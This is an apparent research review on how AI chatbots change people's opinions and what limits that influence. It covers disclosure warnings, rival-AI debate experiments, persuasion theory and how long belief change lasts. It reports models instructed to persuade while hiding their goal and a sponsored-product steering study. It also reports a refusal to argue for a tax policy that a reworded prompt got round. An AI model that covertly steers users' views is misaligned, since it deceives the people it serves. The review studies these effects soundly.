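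### Telling people what the chatbot wants

People who recognise an attempt to persuade them tend to resist it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested how much chatbot users need to know before they resist. Their chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, argued for one of 60 British policies over two to six turns. They told every participant that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. A third of the participants received no other notice. Another third also read, on a card and on a banner shown throughout the chat, that their partner was an AI.

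The last group read this too, but their card added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". They learned which position it would defend and that it was instructed not to reveal its goal, and they could read the instructions word for word. The card stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people without a notice, 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI label, and 6.3 points among those who saw the full disclosure. In every group, 98 or 99 percent of participants knew that they had been talking to an AI, which is probably why the label made no difference. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) likewise reports that believing the partner was ChatGPT neither helped nor hurt persuasion, while believing it was a human expert helped. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers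 to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, as the ineffective label did here.

The full disclosure seems to have made people read more critically. They rated their counterarguing about half a point higher on the seven-point scale than people who saw only the label, and they found the conversation more manipulative. They were not noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than participants who saw no notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing after opinion, so they cannot show that it caused the smaller shift in opinion. They had also picked policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

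A much vaguer warning had a similar proportional effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot, which argued against their initial view unless they had started near the middle. Some first read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

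Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change of opinion by 48 percent (margin of error 37 to 60 percent), an average of only about 2 points. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

Roughly half of the shift remained even after a good warning. A warning gives people a reason for doubt but no contrary facts, so a user who knows little about housing policy may become suspicious without being able to say what is wrong, whereas an informed opponent could. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that warnings may become less effective as people get used to them.

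### Why the same announcement hardly affected debunking

Costello and colleagues also told some participants in advance what the chatbot would try to do, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. The table gives the average shift in the direction the chatbot argued, on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Experiment | Subject | What the warned participants read | Shift without warning | Shift with warning |
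|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | British policies | The chatbot's goal, method and actual instructions, plus a banner | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Orchinik and Rand | American political questions | A general warning about persuasion and one-sided information | 8.4 | about half as much |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories that participants believed | One sentence announcing the attempt to persuade | 10.9 | 9.1 |

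Imprecise estimates explain part of the apparent conflict. Costello and colleagues had only 132 people in the warned group and could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. Their best estimate is that the announcement reduced the effect by 1.8 points, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 2.5. They put the probability that at least half of the effect remained at 97 percent or more, so a halving is unlikely, but a loss of a quarter or a third would fit the data well.

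The difference in wording probably matters too. Participants in the debunking experiment read that the AI would try to persuade them, and then that it was "neutral and non-judgmental". The two political warnings instead cast doubt on the chatbot's candour. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked without mentioning what the particular chatbot intended. People may therefore be reacting less to being told that a chatbot is trying to persuade them than to the suggestion that it may be leaving things out.

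The topic is another possible explanation. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Also, in the debunking conversations, the chatbot disputed a belief that the participant had just described. Its aim would have been obvious from the first reply, so announcing it could add little.

The debunking chatbot was usually arguing for the better-supported conclusion, which may also matter. If a warning makes people examine arguments more closely, good evidence should hold up better than a selective case. Warnings would then hinder misleading persuasion more than accurate correction, but these experiments cannot separate that effect from those of wording and subject. A good first test would be to show the full disclosure card before a debunking conversation.

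Distrust of AI made people only modestly more resistant to debunking. Combining three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the effect of debunking grew by about 2 points with each step up a seven-step scale of trust in AI. Even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by 10.7 points more than a comparison group did.

Disclosure also did little when people had no opinion to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had frequent readers choose an e-book with a chatbot's help from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to push sponsored titles, 61.2 percent of participants picked one, against 22.4 percent of those using a search engine that listed those titles near the top. Warning participants in advance and labeling each promoted book "Sponsored"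 lowered the figure only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. A shopper who knows none of the books has little to argue back with, and perhaps little reason to, since a sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable.

### What the chatbot refuses or volunteers

Chatbots sometimes decline to take a side. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked GPT-5.6-terra to argue for a flat tax rate "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". In five of ten trial runs, it refused and offered a comparison of tax systems instead. When the researchers changed the ending to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", the model argued for the policy in all ten new runs. They report no such problem with the other 59 policies.

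AI companies also publish rules on balance. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a rulebook under which the company's models should avoid steering users with an agenda. According to the same announcement, users and developers (the businesses and individuals who build products on a model) can override most of the guidelines. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rule about taking an objective point of view as "user-level", which means it can be overridden in this way. The rulebook also forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, developers may not present a chatbot as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and those who break OpenAI's policies can lose access to its models.

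In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promises that its Claude models will give balanced answers to political questions. It trains them to treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* reports that the company has tested this with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

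Anthropic was testing its own product, although it published the method so that others could repeat the test. Each pair approaches a subject from opposing sides, so the test measures whether a model treats both sides equally, not whether it protects users from one-sided argument. A model can treat both sides equally by arguing just as hard for whichever one the user requests, and two users with opposite requests would then each hear one side.

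Independent persuasion experiments show that balance is a default setting that a short instruction can switch off. Hackenburg and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was most consistently the best persuader. GPT-5.6-terra followed its instruction to argue for a policy without revealing that goal, which comes close to what OpenAI forbids developers to do. In the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in steering among five leading models, including one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These results don't prove that the models are biased when people ask them ordinary questions.

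A persuasive chatbot may still mention the other side's arguments, but in its own framing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed the model to anticipate common misconceptions and address them with facts, so the user would encounter opposing arguments mainly as errors to be corrected.

Sources can also either restrain the chatbot or help it persuade. A reference lets a suspicious user check a claim elsewhere, and Kubsch counts following up citations as part of vigilance. But the same instructions called for the chatbot to cite studies and experts in order to persuade, and in the debunking experiment, beliefs changed more in conversations that relied more on sources and experts. A citation restrains the chatbot only if the user looks it up and the source exists. In one check that Kubsch mentions, 44.5 percent of the references were fabricated in research proposals that a leading model had drafted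 without access to the literature.

### Who decides whether the assistant pushes back

All of these protections depend on whoever configures the system. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that instructing a chatbot to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. That result is encouraging, but the operator decides whether to include the instruction, and a campaign that wants to mislead people has a strong incentive to leave it out.

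Developers have the final say over what operators can do, but their own rules can change too. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the rulebook an evolving document. Developers also face political pressure over these rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes accusations from the right that models are unfair to conservative views. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equal access to the technology, developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

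An independent rival is useful because the persuader does not control it. A party cannot edit its opponent's leaflets, and the opponent has its own motive to find the weak points in the party's case. An assistant's restraint is less independent, because a persuader who runs the assistant can influence it. That restraint is most dependable in an ordinary chatbot that nobody has told to persuade, which will often give the other side's best arguments when asked. A campaign decides how its own chatbot handles that request, so a user who wants an independent reply would have to turn to another person or to a second AI under someone else's control.

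## What changes when a second AI argues the other side

The most direct way to test how much a missing rival matters is to add one. Economists have used theoretical models to study what happens when a persuader gains an opponent. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have run experiments in which people hear either one AI adviser or two that disagree. Most of these experiments ask people to judge facts rather than form political opinions, so they mainly measure whether people reach the right answer.

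### A prosecutor without an opponent

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a lone persuader can achieve without lying. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report everything the investigation finds honestly. The judge knows all this, including what the prosecutor wants.

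With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent. The prosecutor does better with a blunter investigation. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but when the defendant is innocent it points to innocence only four times in seven and to guilt the other three. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. For a defendant in that group, the probability of guilt is

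30 / (30 + 30) = 50 percent

When guilt and innocence are equally likely, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

She also gains nothing from the evidence. With it, she decides 70 of 100 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), but she would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone. A persuader who makes only true statements can therefore change many of a perfectly rational listener's decisions and leave the listener no better off.

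### What a defence lawyer changes

A defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can order any test would try to clear the 30 innocent people whom the judge is about to convict. Doing so would bring convictions down to 30 percent. The defence can't push them any lower, because the prosecutor can guarantee that figure with an investigation that reveals everything. Neither side can gain by leaving some doubt in place. If the judge would convict a group in which 80 percent are guilty, the defence gains by picking out the innocent fifth. The prosecutor likewise gains by picking out the guilty tenth of a group she would acquit. The testing stops only when the judge knows who is guilty, so she decides every case correctly.

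This result depends on what each side is able to reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. Competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, compared with collusion, only if each persuader can alone add enough to what the others have revealed to reach any more informative outcome that the group could have produced. This demanding condition holds if every persuader can run any test, as in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), but it fails if, for example, a defence lawyer has no money for tests.

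Another condition is that the listener must have a different best action for every possible state of the world. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier work by Ravindran and Cui guarantees that directly opposed persuaders reveal everything only if this condition holds. The judge meets it, with two verdicts for two possible truths, but a voter choosing between two candidates on the basis of dozens of facts does not.

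*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a different problem, in which persuaders hold facts that anyone can verify and choose which to disclose. A sophisticated listener may not need a rival speaker. If a seller won't discuss a car's accident record, the buyer assumes the worst, so a seller with a clean record has good reason to show it. A less sophisticated listener doesn't notice the omission. Competition between persuaders doesn't always protect this listener, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one wants to reveal what the other would hide. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy is probably closer to the less sophisticated listener, with little idea of what the answer left out.

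A laboratory experiment gives the theory some support. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye compared lone persuaders with competing pairs who revealed information in turn. The lone persuaders used noisy evidence much as the prosecutor does. The pairs revealed more in total, and whoever went first relied less on noisy evidence.

### When persuaders offer interpretations

In all these models, persuaders supply evidence, and everyone agrees on what it means. But much political argument is about how to interpret facts that both sides accept, such as a fall in crime after a change in policing. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study persuaders who interpret known facts, and find that competition between them may fail to inform the audience.

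They assume that people favour the interpretation that fits the facts best, meaning the one that makes those facts look most likely to have happened. But a close fit limits how far the facts can move anyone. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities,

new belief ≤ old belief / probability of the facts under the interpretation

Suppose a voter thinks it 30 percent likely that the policing change works. If an interpretation gives the fall in crime a 50 percent chance of happening overall, it can raise the voter's belief to 60 percent at most. If it gives the fall a 90 percent chance, it can raise the belief only to about 33 percent. Rivals competing to fit the facts best therefore move towards interpretations that make the facts likely anyway, and the voter stays close to the original belief even if the fall in crime was good evidence.

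So a rival chatbot can reduce how much people change their opinions without making those opinions more accurate. If an experiment finds smaller shifts when a second chatbot joins in, that alone doesn't show that the second chatbot helped people find the truth.

### From hidden stories to stronger models

AI safety researchers became interested in rival advisers because they wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare these debates with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct about half the time.

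*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which judges answered questions about a story that only the advisers could read. With human advisers, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing one adviser. With AI advisers, they were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after hearing one adviser, so adding a second AI adviser made no detectable difference.

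The null result is probably explained by how poor the AIs of the time were at misleading people. They argued for wrong answers much less convincingly than humans did, and they quoted the story less than half as densely. Human advisers who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors judges made with a lone human adviser arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent with access to the same story can point out. A rival helped little against a weak persuader, but current models are better at changing minds than championship debaters.

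A year later Akbir Khan and colleagues ran debates between stronger models, again about texts the judge couldn't see. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that Khan's non-expert human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, which suggests that skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. But the hidden text matters, since in 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues, using AI models as judges, found that when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

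### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closer to public argument, because its participants already had views on the subject. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. They asked the participants to judge whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, participants talked to one GPT-4o adviser assigned to argue either that the claim was true or that it was false. In another 448, they heard two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides over three rounds and could question either.

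Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two advisers and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with one. The final 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes mainly from people with mainstream beliefs, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with two advisers than with one. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

People also changed their answers less often when they heard both sides. The table lists helpful and harmful changes separately, as percentages of all sessions. Some entries were calculated by subtraction from the totals Rahman and colleagues report.

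| Participants and advisers | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Changed either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs, one AI | 22.9 | 15.4 | 38.3 |
| Mainstream beliefs, two AIs | 8.6 | 15.5 | 24.1 |
| Sceptical beliefs, one AI | 14.9 | 19.9 | 34.8 |
| Sceptical beliefs, two AIs | 10.6 | 17.6 | 28.2 |

Among people with mainstream beliefs, the rival AI prevented well over half of the harmful reversals and left corrections as common as before. It therefore did more than make people stick to their first answers, which would have made corrections rarer too. Among sceptics, both kinds of change were somewhat rarer, but none of those differences is statistically clear.

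Participants' stated confidence also tracked their accuracy better after a debate between two advisers than after hearing one, though they were overconfident in both conditions. In the mainstream group, people who stuck to a wrong answer became 20.0 points more confident after hearing one adviser and 9.9 points more confident after hearing two.

Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges, so those results are not evidence of how people respond.

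### The price of a rival when the first adviser is right

The lone adviser in these experiments argues for a false answer about half the time, so it is a pessimistic stand-in for an ordinary chatbot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) raises the objection that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not have chosen may make the single-adviser condition look artificially bad.

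Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much depends on this. When the lone adviser argued for the truth, participants ended up right in about 84 percent of sessions. When it argued for a falsehood, they ended up right in about 37 percent. The debate's 70 percent falls in between. If these numbers held elsewhere, a single adviser would beat a pair of opposed ones once it argued for the truth more than about 70 percent of the time:

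84 × 0.7 + 37 × 0.3 ≈ 70

The break-even point is rough, since people might also trust an adviser more once they had found it usually right. But it does mean that a rival works like insurance for users, who often don't know whether their chatbot is honest and well informed or working for a campaign. An opponent makes users of an honest, well-informed chatbot less accurate, because some of its bad arguments succeed, but users gain a great deal from one when their chatbot is working for a campaign.

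### A newer test with unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as both debater and lone adviser. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, and each person saw a single session. A total of 507 people took part across five experiments.

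Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A session with one adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after. This agrees with the COVID-19 results, but two things weaken the comparison between the groups. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, small enough that chance alone could produce the 9-point gap between their final scores.

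Two other tests found no reliable effect. Some participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject, to see whether the correction carried over. They got 58.4 percent right, which is not reliably better than guessing between two answers. Others read a debate and then discussed it in writing with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent during the discussion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Talking to both advocates apparently added little once people had read both cases, although the test could have missed a small benefit.

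### No test yet on a political issue

As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have had people talk to two chatbots on opposite sides of a political issue and measured how far their opinions moved. The COVID-19 study is the closest in format, but its claims had correct answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' work on British policies is the closest in scale, but every participant faced one persuader at a time.

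The experiments on factual claims may not predict what such a test would find. An opponent can refute a false claim about masks, but whether a country should raise its minimum wage depends partly on facts and partly on how much weight people give to low-paid workers or small firms, and an opponent can't refute that weighting. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's argument would apply more strongly to such questions, so opinions might move less.

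A good test would need four groups: one talking to chatbot A, one to chatbot B, one to both, and a comparison group talking to neither. Suppose A alone raises support for a policy by 12 points and B alone lowers it by 4. If their effects simply add, support should rise by 8 points among people who hear both. If it rises by only 2, B is having a larger effect than it has alone, presumably by undermining what A said. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, the average change would probably be near zero in either case. The researchers would then have to look at how many individuals moved, as Rahman and colleagues did.

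Experiments with a rival chatbot would also need to separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of its mere presence. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) put people in a three-way text conversation with an AI persuader and a second AI playing another listener. People's attitudes changed more when the second AI gave in and less when it stayed unpersuaded. The second AI was a fellow listener rather than an advocate for the other side, so part of a rival chatbot's effect might come from people simply seeing someone disagree.

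### When the second AI agrees with the first

The same tendency to go along with others makes a second AI harmful when it sides with the first. In *Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018), animated characters recommended films. Either one character gave six arguments or two characters gave three each, and the pairs were generally more persuasive. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), three AI agents that disagreed with the user shifted opinions further than one did, but only on one of the topics. Five agents that agreed with the user made opinions more extreme than three did.

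Consulting another chatbot is therefore no safeguard in itself. Users who hear the same slant twice may take the agreement for independent confirmation.

Collina and colleagues give a precise condition under which several biased AIs protect a user. Their example is a doctor who consults medical assistants made by drug companies. Each assistant values better treatment for the patient but gives a bonus to its own company's drug. No assistant shares the doctor's goals, but if companies A and B make the only two drugs available, the bonuses offset each other, and the average of the assistants' goals ranks the treatments exactly as the doctor does.

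The general condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals, plus a constant, stays within a distance ε of the user's goals for every action and every state of the world. The user's goals then lie approximately in the convex hull of the AIs' goals, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, when no company could do better by changing only its own assistant, the user loses at most 2ε compared with consulting a single AI that shares her goals completely.

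In equilibrium, no company would gain by switching its assistant to giving the doctor perfect advice, so the weighted average of the companies' payoffs would not rise after such a switch either. That average is within ε of the doctor's own payoff, both before and after the switch. Perfect advice could therefore improve her result by at most 2ε, which means her current result is within 2ε of the best available.

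A shared bias breaks the protection because averaging can't remove it. Suppose benefit is measured from 0 to 1 and each company's assistant adds a bonus of 0.2 to its own drug. If the two drugs are the only options, the average adds 0.1 to both, so their ranking doesn't change and ε is zero. But suppose the best treatment might be no drug. The average still adds 0.1 to each drug and nothing to the no-drug option. The best single constant is then 0.05, which is off by 0.05 for every option, so ε is 0.05 and the guarantee permits a loss of 0.1. If company A owned both assistants, the average would add 0.2 to drug A alone, and the permitted loss would double. Two political chatbots from opposed parties could also fail through a shared bias, since they would check each other only where the parties disagree.

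The proof also depends on demanding assumptions. The user must know how each assistant tends to respond, consult all of them and draw the correct conclusions from what they tell her. It must also make no difference which assistant supplies the perfect advice. Collina and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in further results, including one for a user who chooses somewhat imperfectly.

Their experiments tested whether the condition is plausible, but did not have anyone consult the AIs. They wrote an instruction to stand in for a person's moral outlook, had a model reword it up to 100 times, and used each version to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average matched the original ratings substantially better than any single version did. On real opinion surveys, a blend of several models' answers also came closer to an individual's views than any one model's answers did. Averaging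 therefore tends to cancel out random differences between models, but it would not remove a leaning that every model had picked up from similar training.

One of their results holds even without a rival in the conversation. If the user tries out every AI and then signs up with whichever serves her best, the companies compete to be chosen. In equilibrium she again does nearly as well as with a fully aligned assistant, provided the condition on goals still holds. A private chat with one AI could then be safe because she could have picked another. This works only if she can tell which AI serves her best. A doctor using an AI can see whether patients recover, but a voter persuaded by a chatbot to support a tax reform may never find out whether the advice was good.

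## How long chatbot-induced belief change lasts

A voter persuaded by a private chat to support a tax reform may not be able to act on that opinion until weeks later, but most chatbot experiments measure opinion within minutes of the conversation. Researchers who have followed up with the same people report very different results. In one experiment, participants had kept nearly all of the change after two months, while in another they had lost well over half of it after one month. Retention is the share of the immediate persuasive effect still measurable at a later date, so an effect that shrinks from 10 points to 4 has a retention of 40 percent.

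### Results after a month or more

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the most lasting change. In conversations of about eight minutes, a chatbot disputed conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a comparison group that chatted about something else, a drop of roughly a fifth from its starting level. When the researchers asked again after 10 days and two months, belief had not changed significantly from its level right after the conversation.

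Other researchers have followed people for two months or longer. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, used a GPT-3.5 chatbot to change opinions on free trade and on legal markets for kidneys. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) tried an AI tutor on people who believed a popular psychology myth, such as the idea that we use only 10 percent of our brains.

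The table covers follow-ups at least a month later that repeated the same question or choice. Effects are in points on the 0 to 100 scale unless marked otherwise. The points for Chen and colleagues are converted from their five-step scale, and those for the 2025 British experiments are approximate.

| Study | Subject | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
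| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | 16.8 | No significant change | Close to 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Immigration policy, chatbot | 5 weeks | 9.1 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Immigration policy, video | 5 weeks | 8.7 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | About 9 | 3 to 4 | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Harris or Trump | About 6 weeks | 2 to 3 | Below 1, not distinguishable from zero | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
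| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies, AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4, not distinguishable from zero | 5% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations, AI | 4.5 months | 21.3 pence | Not detectable | – |
| *Durable attitude change using active processing*, 2025 | Kidney markets, free trade | 18 weeks | Opinion shifted | Still shifted overall | – |
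| Corbett and Tangen, 2025 | Psychology myths | 2 months | Belief fell more than with a textbook passage | Still lower than without correction, but level with the textbook | – |

Every study that reported a retention figure, except the conspiracy experiment, found that the belief change faded substantially. Retention was lowest after the longest delays, but it did not decline at a steady rate.

### Fast at first, then slowly

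If an effect lost the same share of its size every month, a single number would describe it. The half-life is the time in which half of the effect disappears:

half-life = delay × ln 2 / ln(1 / retention)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the 2025 British experiments, people still kept 36 percent of the effect of their first chat after one month and 42 percent of the effect of their second, which gives half-lives of about 0.7 and 0.8 months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their later experiments. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, which gives a half-life of about 3.6 months.

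No constant rate of decay fits both results. With a half-life of 0.8 months, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.002 points in ten months, far too small for any survey to detect. With a half-life of 3.6 months, more than 80 percent of the effect would remain after one month, about twice what the 2025 experiments found.

The ten-month estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and participants in one of the three experiments had waited only about five months. But even if the true remaining effect were 0.4 points and everyone had waited only five months, the half-life would be about one month, still longer than in the 2025 experiments.

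The two results suggest that people lose much of the change within weeks and the rest much more slowly. Joining them into one curve gives a half-life of six to seven months after the first month. Memory fades similarly. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he forgot lists of meaningless syllables quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

That curve combines different groups of people, though. The later conversations were also longer, covered fewer issues and mostly used newer models, so they may have left a more durable impression. Measuring the same people several times, as the Waterloo thesis did after 1, 7 and 18 weeks, would give a firmer answer. Its chatbot used four kinds of argument, all of which changed opinion at first. Most of the changes lasted a week, but at seven weeks only arguments in the form of stories still had an effect. Overall, opinion was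 still shifted at 18 weeks.

At the 2025 rate, the effect should shrink by about a third within two weeks. Studies that stopped at two weeks mostly report less fading, but they were often too small to rule out a loss of a third. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised people's intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was the same size 14 days later, but with 400 participants, a loss of nearly half is still within the margin of error.

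Two studies of moral judgment were much smaller. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), with about 50 participants, found that a chatbot's influence was at least as large two weeks later as on the day of the conversation. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that the influence of a chatbot programmed with an ethics of duty partly faded, while the influence of one programmed to judge actions by their consequences did not fade significantly. About 60 people talked to each chatbot.

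An average also doesn't show who kept the change. The 1.9 points left after ten months could mean that everybody kept about a seventh of their shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the others returned to their original views. The difference would matter in an election, where a small lasting shift in everybody's opinion might change very few votes.

### People who do not come back

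Some participants never answered the follow-up survey. About 86 percent returned in the conspiracy experiment, 84 percent in the one on Harris and Trump, 66 percent in the immigration experiment and roughly two-thirds in the September 2026 re-contact. If people the chatbot persuaded more deeply were more likely to return, the follow-up would overstate how long the effect lasted.

Researchers can test how much dropout matters by assuming that everyone who dropped out returned to their original opinion. Under that assumption, the conspiracy effect was 12.7 points instead of 16.8, and retention in the election experiment fell from 34 to 25 percent. Retention in the immigration experiment would fall from 57 percent to about 37. The assumption is pessimistic, since the people who dropped out probably kept some of the change too, but the true figures could be even lower if those people ended up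 further from the chatbot's position than they started.

Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between the groups. If a chatbot annoys the people who most oppose its position and they skip the follow-up, the remaining chatbot group will look more favourable to that position than the comparison group, even if nobody changed their mind. In the September 2026 re-contact, people who had talked to an AI returned at the same rate as those who had talked to a human. The AI's lead also remained when Hackenburg and colleagues gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones. They had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, so they were freer to choose their analysis after seeing the data, but they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

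### Two ways of measuring what is left

The simplest measure of a lasting effect is the randomised follow-up effect, which is the difference in average opinion, weeks later, between everyone assigned to one conversation and everyone assigned to the other. When Lin and colleagues contacted people in the American election experiment again after about 41 days, the estimated effect on candidate preference was 26 percent of the original, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

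The better-known figure of about a third comes from a different calculation, which Lin and colleagues call persistence analysis. They took the amount each person moved during the conversation and used it to predict how far that person was from their starting point at the follow-up:

change at follow-up = *a* + *b* × (change right after the chat) + *c* × (starting opinion)

The key number, *b*, was 0.34. Among participants with the same starting opinion, those who had moved 10 points further were, on average, 3.4 points further along at the follow-up.

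Persistence analysis is more sensitive than a randomised comparison of averages. People whose beliefs didn't change during the chat have no change to lose, so they only add noise to the comparison. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 experiments in which part of the effect always lasted. Persistence analysis gave a significant result in 85 percent of them, while the randomised comparison did so in only 41 percent. A nonsignificant randomised comparison is therefore weak evidence that an effect has disappeared.

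Random assignment determined which chatbot people talked to, but not how far they moved. Suppose 100 people chat about a candidate and 100 others do not. Right after the chat, 20 people in the first group have each moved 20 points towards the candidate, which raises the group's average by 4 points. A month later, those 20 are still 8 points above where they began, and nobody else has moved. Persistence analysis divides the remaining 8 points by the original 20, which gives 40 percent. The randomised comparison gives the same figure, because the group's average is still up by 1.6 points, which is 40 percent of 4.

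Now suppose those 20 people were already open to the candidate, and a month of news would have moved them 8 points even without the chat. The comparison group contains 20 similar people, who also move 8 points. Both groups rise by an average of 1.6 points, so none of the chat's effect remains. Persistence analysis would still give about 36 percent, because the people who moved during the chat have risen much more than the average of everyone else.

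Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They argue that a misleading outside influence is unlikely, since the first two measurements were only about eight minutes apart and the third came more than a month later. This argument covers events during the conversation but not the example above, which needs only a lasting openness that makes some people respond both to the chat and to later news.

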